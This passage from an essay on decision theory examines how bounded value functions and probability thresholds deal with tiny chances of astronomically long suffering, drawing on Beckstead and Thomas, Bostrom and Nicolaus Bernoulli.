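But this formula implies that a victim should take terrible risks. A trillion years of suffering for certain has an expected badness of 0.99. A gamble with a 98% chance of 10^42 years of suffering and a 2% chance of immediate release has an expected badness of only 0.98. The formula favours the gamble, although the likely result is 10^30 times as much suffering. Beckstead and Thomas find such limits especially implausible for suffering, because added years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

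A limit on the total badness of the universe would have another strange consequence. If distant galaxies already contained enough suffering to bring the total close to the limit, tormenting one more mind would make almost no difference. A limit on how bad each life can be avoids this, but it makes 10^42 years of suffering for one mind far less bad than the same amount divided among many minds. It also still implies that the victim should take the gamble.

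### Ignoring very unlikely outcomes

In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Beckstead and Thomas point out that in some cases this would mean ignoring every outcome. In the dark energy example, each exact value of x has zero probability, even though one must be correct.

A more careful version ignores only the best and worst extremes, except to break ties. If we leave out the smallest values of x, which have a combined probability of 1 in 100,000, the expected limit falls from infinity to about 12 times the limit at today's density. If we leave out only the most extreme 1 in 10 billion, it is about 23 times that limit, so the exact threshold makes little difference here.

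It matters a lot in other cases. If we ignored probabilities below a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a chance of 10^42 years of suffering that fell just below the threshold would count for less than a chance of one day of suffering just above it. Endless computation might also be too likely to ignore. Someone might think there was a 1 in 10 chance that dark energy would fade to nothing and, if it did, a 1 in 1,000 chance that a cruel controller would build a machine that ran forever. They would put the combined chance at 1 in 10,000, which is above the threshold. Bostrom notes that a threshold low enough to include nuclear accidents in our calculations also includes possibilities with infinite value.

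Bostrom also considers ignoring all infinite outcomes, however likely they are. That wouldn't help with the dark energy example, where every outcome is finite. Following this rule, we would also disregard a mind's endless torment even if we were nearly certain it would happen.

### Why every response has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty doesn't depend on expected value. A version of their argument that uses suffering starts with one year of suffering for certain. We then make the suffering ten times as long and reduce its probability by 0.1%, which seems worse. After 50,000 such changes, the chance of any suffering is less than one in 10^21, but the suffering would last 10^50,000 years.

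If every change makes the prospect worse, the last prospect should be worse than the first. Someone who accepts this would choose a year of certain suffering to avoid a risk of less than one in 10^21. Someone who rejects it must say either that at least one change makes the suffering ten times as long and only slightly less likely without making things worse, or that a series of changes for the worse can leave us no worse off. Beckstead and Thomas find none of these options comfortable.

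A firm physical limit would make the problem much milder. If no mind could suffer for longer than 10^42 years, the series would have to stop after 42 changes. Nearly everyone would agree that the result, a roughly 96% chance of suffering for 10^42 years, is worse than one certain year. Using expected value would still lead to surprising conclusions, since a one in 10^41 chance of the full 10^42 years would count as much as ten certain years. But any chance smaller than one in 10^42 would count for less than one certain year. We would have to be completely certain of the limit to rely on it, though, because even a one in 10^100 chance that suffering could be endless would make the expected total infinite again.
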